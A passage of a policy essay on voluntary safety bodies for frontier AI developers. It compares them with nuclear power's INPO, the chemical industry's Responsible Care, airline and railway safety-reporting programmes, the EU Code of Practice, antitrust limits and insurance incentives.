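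Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes priority in federal contracts for developers that lead on safety, and perhaps a 10 per cent tax credit for customers who use certified models. If a contract depended on good standing in a safety body, a company that left would lose the contract, a penalty similar to a nuclear operator's loss of insurance. This would work best on developers that sell a lot to the government.

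### The European Union's Code of Practice

Europe rewards companies for joining but doesn't require it. The AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, so they don't have to guess whether a mandate will come. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

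A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, said it would concentrate on whether signatories kept to the Code and might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. Signing saves a developer money if keeping to the Code costs less than proving compliance independently.

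The first list of roughly two dozen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so it presumably thought it could prove compliance more cheaply in its own way, or that the law would change.

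xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. For xAI, at least, the work on severe risks seems to have been the acceptable part. A safety body that combines safety duties with other demands may lose members for reasons that have little to do with safety.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. A large investigation usually takes longer than the four months from August to early December, so it is too early to tell whether refusing to sign has harmed Meta. If the Commission ends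 up treating signatories and non-signatories alike, companies will have little reason to sign a demanding code next time.

### Antitrust law as a cost of joining

Law can also keep companies out. If the risk of an antitrust case raises the expected cost of membership from 30 to 45, the firm in the basic example will join only if the chance of a mandate is at least 45 per cent. Nine days after Amodei called for slower development and several rivals agreed with him, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is different from making a deal with that rival, but a court may take years to decide which the companies did, and a successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

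The companies' requests for antitrust protection varied. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI needed no waiver for its current talks with Anthropic and Google (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, so his statement doesn't settle whether the companies would need a waiver to agree on the pace of development.

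Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill in July. Schiff's office argues in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that developers are the first to notice foreign attempts to copy their models but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors. The bill would give them an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim once someone has sued. According to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the defence would cover limited delays and restrictions as well as shared information, provided that companies notify the Justice Department in writing. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risk worse.

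Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable cites one unnamed person's claim that the Schiff-Banks bill had become part of the defence bill. Neither report shows that the exemption became law.

Supporters of legal protection say that uncertainty alone does harm. Lawfare published an argument in March that merely perceiving a risk can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated only each other's released models, perhaps because of antitrust concerns. This is suggestive, but neither company needed a legal reason to keep an unreleased model from its main competitor. An advocate quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) argues more convincingly that companies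 with legal protection "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted official guidance. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court wouldn't accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Another expert warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

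The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. Volunteers on its committee, including an officer of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's device violated the code. The leading maker's sales staff used the letter against the competitor, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society liable. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes a similar danger in AI, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

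Guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably be enough for sharing attack signatures or incident reports, but they have offered little so far. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central found no replacement by July 2026, although the Justice Department has since considered new guidance. The department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. But Mondaq notes that official guidance governs only how the agencies use their discretion. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts may find the guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

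In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most useful thing a joint body could provide is assurance about the pace of development, but an agreement to slow development would need more protection than guidance can give. Developers who want binding limits on pace probably need a statute. The brokers' example suggests that the statute should include public supervision, so that members can't decide alone what counts as safety.

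### When a broken pledge becomes deception

Joining a voluntary body can create legal duties too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers. Under its 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone.

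The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break promises no law required them to make. In 2014 a dozen companies settled FTC charges that they still claimed to belong to a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' data after letting their certification lapse. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first case usually ends in an order without a fine, and large penalties come if the company disobeys the order.

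If a signatory of the White House Accord told customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, provided that customers cared about the audit. The Accord companies' statement that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of that month is much harder to enforce, because a company that misses the date can say it tried.

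Openly withdrawing a pledge usually carries less legal risk than quietly ignoring it. After Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, for example, new customers had less reason to rely on that promise. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that kept advertising a promise it had stopped following or had never meant to keep.

Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC chooses to act, since private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws and may be more willing to act. Consequences for breaking a pledge give customers more reason to trust it, but also encourage company lawyers to write "aim to" instead of "will".

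### Do voluntary bodies delay binding law?

Critics object that companies form voluntary bodies to avoid stricter government rules. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes self-regulation as a potentially powerful way to forestall such rules, because an industry can show legislators that it can police itself. A body may delay rules even if its founders don't intend it to, because officials who are unsure what to require can easily decide to wait for its results, and then wait again when the results are inconclusive.

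Arbel replies that voluntary practice prepares for law. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models safe, so a legislature that acted now might require the wrong things. Companies and auditors can develop tests in the meantime. Even if Congress doesn't act, courts may treat the best practices as the standard of reasonable care when someone sues for negligence. Arbel's examples include Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, and the institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

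The Volvo example supports both sides. The company showed that the belt worked, but federal law did not require seat belts in new American cars until nine years later. Volvo was also a single manufacturer with a product to sell, so its success is weak evidence of how a joint body affects legislation.

There are signs that AI companies are preparing for federal law. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, which could draw on auditors and methods developed under voluntary arrangements. OpenAI supports the House framework behind it, according to Asianet Newsable, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Both companies are also planning the Standards Authority, and their support for legislation is a reason to doubt that they want it only to avoid federal law. But the House framework and Anthropic's draft would both override some state laws, so the companies could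 be preparing for federal law while escaping some state laws.

A body that publishes its test methods, audit results and failures gives legislators material they can use to write a law. If it keeps them private, legislators have a reason to wait but learn little in the meantime. In the threat models, though, even a good body faces a difficulty, because firms join partly to make a law less likely. If the chance of a mandate stayed at 50 per cent whether or not a firm joined, joining would cost it 65 on average, even if all its voluntary work counted towards the mandate, while staying out would cost 50. The firm would therefore join only if it expected this to delay the law somewhat. The European Code avoids this problem because its signatories are rewarded under a law that already exists.

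## How members hold one another to the standard: nuclear power and chemicals

A company that joined a safety body to make a law less likely, or to look responsible, still has to decide how much of the promised work to do. In the six-firm example, a member that secretly skipped its safety measure did four times as well as the members that kept their word. Two American industries dealt with this temptation differently after disasters. Nuclear operators founded a new body in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and show the results to every chief executive. Chemical companies launched a programme through their existing trade association in 1989, and each assessed its own performance.

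### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the surprising success of the self-regulation that followed. The title refers to how each company's future depended partly on its most careless peer after the accident, because another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against every plant in the country.

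INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, who watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives. The team then presents its findings in person to the company's chief executive. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The public doesn't see the reports or ratings, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly. But once a year INPO's president shows the assembled chief executives how every plant scored. An executive whose plant got a 5 sits among peers who know that an accident at his plant could ruin theirs.

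No statute requires nuclear operators to belong to INPO, but insurance makes it hard for them to leave. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to their plants and requires them to be INPO members. Federal rules require a licensed operator to carry insurance for cleaning up its site after an accident, so a company that left INPO could lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping the licence it needs to run its plant.

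The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also inspects plants itself and can order them to shut down. Operators therefore knew that if INPO failed to persuade them, the NRC could compel them.

### What happened when Peach Bottom resisted

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, responded to INPO's warnings with improvement programmes that did not fix the underlying problems. Austin (1988), a letter from one of its executives to the NRC, enclosed a long report that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board. The report is INPO's own account, but the company accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response.

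| Date | INPO and the NRC | Philadelphia Electric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and supervisors unwilling to correct staff | Began an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5 | Senior managers responded defensively |
| June 1986 | The NRC fined the company $200,000 | Began a broader programme after meeting the NRC in August |
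| October 1986 | INPO raised the rating to 4 | Put outside engineers on every shift |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut after reports of operators sleeping on duty | Asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the rating to 5 again | Announced a reorganisation in October |
| January 1988 | Pate wrote to the board | Said it was seeking an outsider to lead its nuclear work |

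INPO identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown and told the chief executive that plant managers hesitated to enforce high standards because they expected head office to overrule them. It then inspected the plant early, made a follow-up visit and wrote a special letter, and Pate met the company's top two executives privately. When the NRC fined the company, it gave a similar diagnosis, blaming complacency among the operators. None of this changed the company enough. A private rating works mainly by embarrassing executives, so it has little effect on those who can explain the criticism away. As late as October 1987, the chief executive asked INPO's team why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

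INPO's inspectors also missed the worst behaviour. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when that changed nothing, they went to the NRC. In the company's later interviews, staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Operators can easily avoid such behaviour while inspectors are visiting. METR's evaluators, who have desks at Anthropic, are in a position more like the engineers' than the inspectors'. Peach Bottom is some evidence that long stays reveal more than short visits, if the people staying can report to someone outside the company.

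King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, Pate's report can't have caused the shutdown, because he wrote it more than nine months after the plant closed.

INPO's strongest measures came after the shutdown. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the interviews. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave way after a long argument. In January he asked the company to send his report to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, and he supplied a copy for every director. NEIL already had a right to see INPO's evaluations, because it had made access to them a condition of insurance in 1984. Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost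 their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held responsible.

A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) to the NRC shows that the company had a new chief executive by August. The plant restarted in 1989. Pate's report probably helped bring about the change in leadership, since directors could no longer blame only the operators. But by then an expensive plant had stood idle for most of a year, and the NRC had publicly rejected the company's explanation of what had gone wrong. INPO might well have failed to change the company's leadership without the shutdown.

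Pate thought the company's recovery plan added so many independent checkers, committees and consultants that its ordinary managers would feel less responsible for safety. His criticism applies to AI developers too, because the White House Accord asks them for an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. All three may be useful, but someone with the power to stop a release still has to feel responsible for it.

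### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public was already turning against the chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In a chapter on trade associations, Nash notes that they have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

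The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by any set amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

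King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's total was

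E = Σ w × e,

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical the plant released and w is that chemical's weight. The weight is one divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so releasing 5,000 pounds of the alcohol counts the same as releasing 1 pound of arsenic. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release, and used the difference between that and E to measure how clean the plant was. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

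Companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than expected for their size and sector. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which looked at changes within each company, found no significant difference. Because that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

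The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing public attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

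### What later studies found

The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems join for help, the programme will look worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this by looking at pressures to join that came from a company's other plants. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join and so enrol its Louisiana plant too. Since that pressure has no direct effect on emissions in Louisiana, any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

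A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership of the programme did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the calculation, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants outside it. The final estimate was that members' plants produced about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants. Two different methods therefore indicate that membership did not make companies cleaner, although it is less certain that it made them dirtier.

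For accidents, however, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Another estimate in the paper, which matched members with similar non-members, was only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

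A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that learns from another member how to run a reactor vessel more safely has good reason to do so even if nobody checks. A body of AI developers that has no sanctions might therefore do well at preventing model theft and keeping agents from damaging customers' systems. It would probably do less about dangers that fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

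The association eventually accepted that self-assessment wasn't enough, and from 2005 members had to get outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a small benefit, and members may already have made the easiest improvements. But a certifier who mainly checks that a company has the right procedures may not find out whether anyone follows them. Auditors hired under the White House Accord could have the same problem.

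### Why careless companies join

A body with a good reputation attracts companies that want to share the reputation without meeting the standard. Suppose outsiders can see only whether a company is a member. Membership is worth 20 to a company if every member meets the standard, and proportionally less if some don't. The fee is 2, and meeting the standard costs another 12. If there are six members and all meet the standard, each is 6 better off than it would be outside.

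Now four careless companies join and pay only the fee. Each gains 18 until outsiders learn that only six members in ten are careful. Membership is then worth 12, so the careless companies still gain 10 each, but the careful ones lose 2 each and would do better to leave or stop doing the work.

If the body inspects its members and expels those that fail, a careless member risks losing the value of the body's name. While the name is worth 20 to a company, the chance of detection has to be at least 60 per cent to offset the 12 it saves by skipping the work. If the name is worth only 12, the company is no better off doing the work even when detection is certain. The threat of expulsion is therefore weakest when the name is damaged, which is when the body most needs it. But if an expelled company also lost insurance worth 200 to it, a 6 per cent chance of detection would be enough, even with the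 damaged name. This link between membership and insurance was INPO's main advantage over the chemical association.

A shared code can hurt careful companies even if the body's reputation holds up. King and Lenox argue that it can act as a smoke screen. Before the code exists, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn about each company from its response. Once every company has formally adopted the same code, a careful company finds it harder to stand out and has less reason to improve further.

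King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies left Responsible Care or that dirty ones rushed in after 1990, so the program did not collapse in the way the example suggests. A large company such as DuPont may gain enough from a better industry reputation to tolerate careless members. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed Responsible Care. Joining may therefore have been worthwhile for careful companies too. Dirtier companies also had the most to learn, so the evidence that they joined doesn't prove that they wanted to hide.

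### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety programmes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They turn these into five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators. Overall, they think such groups can do important work in AI by drawing on developers' expertise. Both industries are success stories, so studying them helps show what success requires but gives little indication of how often such programmes succeed. Chemicals would have been a useful third case.

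INPO benefited from the lack of competition among its members. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices, so an engineer from one company could spend weeks in another's plant without threatening its business. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An engineer from OpenAI would be an excellent judge of Anthropic's controls, but Anthropic would be foolish to let a competitor's engineer in. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, though they probably know less than a competitor's engineers about how people in such a company cut corners. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which suggests that the absence of competition mattered more for starting the body than for keeping it.

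Nuclear operators also share the cost of a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. No similar rule covers AI developers. An AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but a smaller scandal at one company may send its customers to another. A developer may therefore welcome a competitor's minor failures, which a nuclear operator seldom does.

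The NRC could close Peach Bottom, and no American agency has equivalent power over AI models in general. The European Commission's power to withdraw models from its market might have some of the same effect on companies that sell there. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, think the NRC's presence was an important reason for INPO's success, because the NRC could punish members who took advantage of the others. Some of INPO's secrecy was also tolerable because the insurer saw its reports and the NRC made its own inspections. If a voluntary AI body kept its ratings secret without either check, the public would have to trust it a great deal.

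One smaller difference would make peer pressure stronger in AI. There are only a handful of leading developers, so their chief executives would find it even harder to hide a bad rating from one another. Another would make inspection harder, because a nuclear plant runs for decades while a developer may replace its best model within months. An inspection every year or two would often come too late, so an AI body would have to examine how a company works as well as what each model can do.

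### Insurance as a way to keep members careful

Insurance could restore some of the pressure to be careful that competition and weak regulation remove. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance makes a company more careful, even though the insurer would cover part of the cost of an accident. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but it did not fund the research.

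Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and each year runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. Safety work costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. Since the company can't lose more than it owns, the work would cut its own expected loss only from $100 million to $50 million a year, so it doesn't do the work. If it had full insurance at a price equal to the expected damage, the work would cut its annual premium from $1 billion to $500 million. The company would then do the work, because it would save $200 million a year after paying for it.

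This works only if the insurer can tell how careful each company is. If every company paid the same premium however careful it was, the developer would save nothing by doing the work and would be even less careful than before. The developer in the example also wouldn't buy the insurance by choice, because it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

Trout divides the question in two. There has to be something for insurance to correct, such as a company too poor to pay for the harm it might do, a race for market share or overconfident founders. Insurers then have to be able to correct it, which depends on:

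- the kind of company they insure;
- the kind of risk, including how large and predictable the losses are;
- the kind of insurer;
- the structure of the insurance market.

Insurers can base a company's premium on its risk, inspect the company, make it bear part of any loss, or refuse to cover it until it adopts better practices. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout thinks insurance helps most with disasters that harm people other than customers, because customers already punish a company for faulty products. This fits the evidence from chemicals, where membership seemed to do more to prevent accidents, which hurt the company itself, than to reduce pollution.

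For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, that covers a few leading developers for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies leave out. A single insurer would prevent a price war, and the developers that owned a mutual would have reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to buy this cover. The requirement would also have to stop a developer from using an insurer it owns alone, since the developer would then still bear the risk itself.

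A mutual could then make membership of a safety body a condition of cover, as NEIL did. The developers would still be competitors, so they would need outside staff to inspect them and keep each company's secrets from the other owners. Pricing would be harder than for reactors, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Some disasters would also be too large for any insurer to pay for, and premiums can't reflect damage that nobody will be able to claim for. Insurance against smaller catastrophes could still give developers a reason to accept inspection, but it would need a law to get started.

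## Protecting what members report: airlines, railways and AI developers

People who work at a plant every day can notice problems before inspectors who visit for a few weeks. At Peach Bottom, control room staff knew before INPO or the regulator that operators were sleeping on duty. But the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, and they may lose their job for reporting it.

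Suppose an airline pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the altitude the controller gave her, but nothing bad happens. If her airline finds out, the punishment will leave her worse off by 100 units, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will find out without her help. She therefore loses 10 units on average by keeping quiet and 100 by reporting the mistake. She keeps quiet, even though her report might have prevented a collision at another airline.

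Now suppose the airline promises not to punish anyone who reports. By reporting, she loses only 2, for the time and embarrassment, and removes the risk of punishment, so she reports. But if she thinks there is more than an 8 per cent chance that the airline will break its promise, she still does better by keeping quiet.

Protected reporting keeps reports confidential or stops anyone from using them to punish the reporter. Employers have a reason to distrust it, because it appeals most to people who expect to be caught. A pilot with only a 1 per cent chance of being caught would risk little by staying silent, so she would have no selfish reason to report even with full protection.

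Companies that report to a joint body face a similar problem, except that they worry about lawsuits, regulators and competitors instead of their boss.

### One report through an airline programme

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is usually an agreement between a US airline, a union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. American Airlines started the first one in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 programs in total, including some for mechanics, dispatchers or flight attendants, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

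The pilot in the example would file a report soon after her flight. An event review committee, with a representative each from the airline, her union and the FAA, would first check that the programme covered the event. The programme gives no protection for intentional disregard of safety, or where there are signs of crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification.

The committee would then try to reach a consensus on what had happened and what to do about it. It might find that two flights with similar call signs were using the same radio frequency and that she had answered a call meant for the other flight. It could recommend that the airline renumber one of the flights and give her extra training. These steps would replace an FAA penalty or company discipline, and the airline should not use her report to punish her.

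In 2008, an independent team reviewed the FAA's approach to safety. Every industry representative and regulator it interviewed supported voluntary reporting and understood that most of the information would never come out otherwise. Yet by the end of that year, pilots at four airlines had no working reporting programme.

### Why programmes lapsed when everyone supported them

Delta's safety-reporting programme for pilots ended in 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. The agreement behind each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all renewed it. The airlines and unions said they wanted the programmes to continue but disagreed about when an airline could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake.

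At American, the pilots' union accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported. The union wanted stronger job protection and rejected any process that labelled its pilots reckless. Management said the programme had worked well. According to *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, a press report from 2008, the airline offered to have teams review every event and to stop disciplining pilots for lapses that weren't reckless. The two sides did not agree, and American told pilots that their protection would end on 13 October. It planned to set up a confidential hotline instead.

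Both positions would have spared a pilot who made an honest mistake, but it was hard to decide which mistakes were honest. A pilot deciding whether to report can't be sure how a manager will later describe her behaviour, and in the example a doubt of 8 per cent was enough to stop her from reporting. An exception for recklessness could therefore discourage many more pilots from reporting than the airline would ever punish.

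The renewal rule made these disputes more dangerous because any party could veto renewal every two years. Robert Sturgell, then acting head of the FAA, said it was in everyone's interest to "separate safety from labor issues". That is hard when either side can pressure the other by letting a safety programme expire.

William Voss, who led the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the renewal requirement. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the largest pilots' union, wanted to keep some form of it, because new managers and union officials have to earn trust again. A permanent programme would be harder to use as leverage in negotiations, but pilots would lose their best remedy if new managers interpreted the promise more narrowly.

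Delta and its pilots agreed to restore their programme in January 2009, after more than two years without one. The revised version resembled the programme at Northwest Airlines, which had merged with Delta in October 2008. Borrowing terms that another group of pilots had already accepted may have made agreement easier. The other three airlines were still negotiating in February 2009, with varying success.

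Comair's reports were also at risk in court, because a confidentiality agreement between an airline, a union and a regulator doesn't bind a judge. In August 2006 one of the airline's jets tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. A federal judge later upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, ruling that Congress could have protected them by law but had not.

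### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

A review committee can correct a problem at one airline, but many accidents have causes that recur across the industry. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has worked on these common causes since 1997. It grew out of alarm over airline safety in 1996, when two crashes in the United States killed 340 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*).

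The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a joint safety body in the full sense, with companies, unions and government agencies all taking part. A CAST presentation lists Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline and airport associations, pilots' unions and the air traffic controllers' union. The FAA, NASA and the Defense Department are also members, and American accident investigators attend as observers. Members decide by consensus, and their commitments are voluntary. The team uses safety data, including voluntary reports, to identify risks and develop remedies, which airlines then choose to adopt.

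The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. There is no good way to separate their effects, because nearly the whole industry took part in CAST and there were no similar airlines outside it for comparison. Some improvement might also have followed a year as bad as 1996 even without a new programme.

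*Aviation Safety*, a government review of the Safer Skies initiative, which included CAST's work, found that the problems the initiative addressed accounted for over three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. But even almost eliminating those problems would not obviously explain a fall of 83 per cent. CAST probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

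CAST's second goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, the government has since moved this work into a wider body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### The railways' promise after East Palestine

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, wanted a reporting programme like those in aviation. It began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 and launched it fully in 2014. The rules on injury compensation gave people on the railways an extra reason to stay silent. Kelley (2025), an investigation for the University of Maryland's Howard Center, explains that injured railway workers are compensated only if they negotiate a settlement or prove the company negligent, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other.

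In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio, and people living within a mile had to leave their homes. The next month, all seven of the largest freight railways said they would join the federal system for reporting close calls, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. A merger soon reduced their number to six.

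| Date | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| March 2023 | All the large freight railways promise to join |
| August 2023 | None has joined |
| January 2024 | Norfolk Southern agrees to a trial at three sites with two unions |
| April 2024 | BNSF agrees to a trial for all its train dispatchers |
| March 2025 | The FRA disbands the group negotiating wider membership |
| August 2025 | BNSF and Norfolk Southern are still the only two taking part, both through trials |
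| April 2026 | The FRA writes some of the protections into regulation; joining remains voluntary |

Norfolk Southern later added a trial for its dispatchers, according to Air Freight News. By 2025, 24 other freight and passenger railways, including Amtrak, were full participants.

In Norfolk Southern's trial, the parties had to define the promise of protection carefully. SMART-TD's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the agreement between the company, two unions and the FRA, gives a worker 48 hours to send a report to NASA. NASA, which has no power to discipline railway workers, removes identifying details and gives a copy to a peer review team drawn from the company, the unions and the FRA. The worker gets a numbered receipt to prove that NASA accepted the report, because NASA keeps no record of who sent it.

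Norfolk Southern then can't discipline that worker over the event, even if it later finds evidence in a locomotive's data recorder. The FRA won't penalise the company either for an event its worker has properly reported. But the team can only recommend remedies, and a second group can reject them. NASA also turns away reports of injuries, serious damage, leaks of hazardous material, crimes and wilful rule-breaking. Workers generally get no protection either if a manager saw them break a rule.

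### The argument about repeat reporters

The large railways objected that careless workers could use the system to escape discipline repeatedly. Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted the power to punish workers who reported the same violation twice within five years, as they said aviation allowed. Vince Verna of the locomotive engineers' union called the system a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program" and told Kelley that the railways had never produced evidence of abuse.

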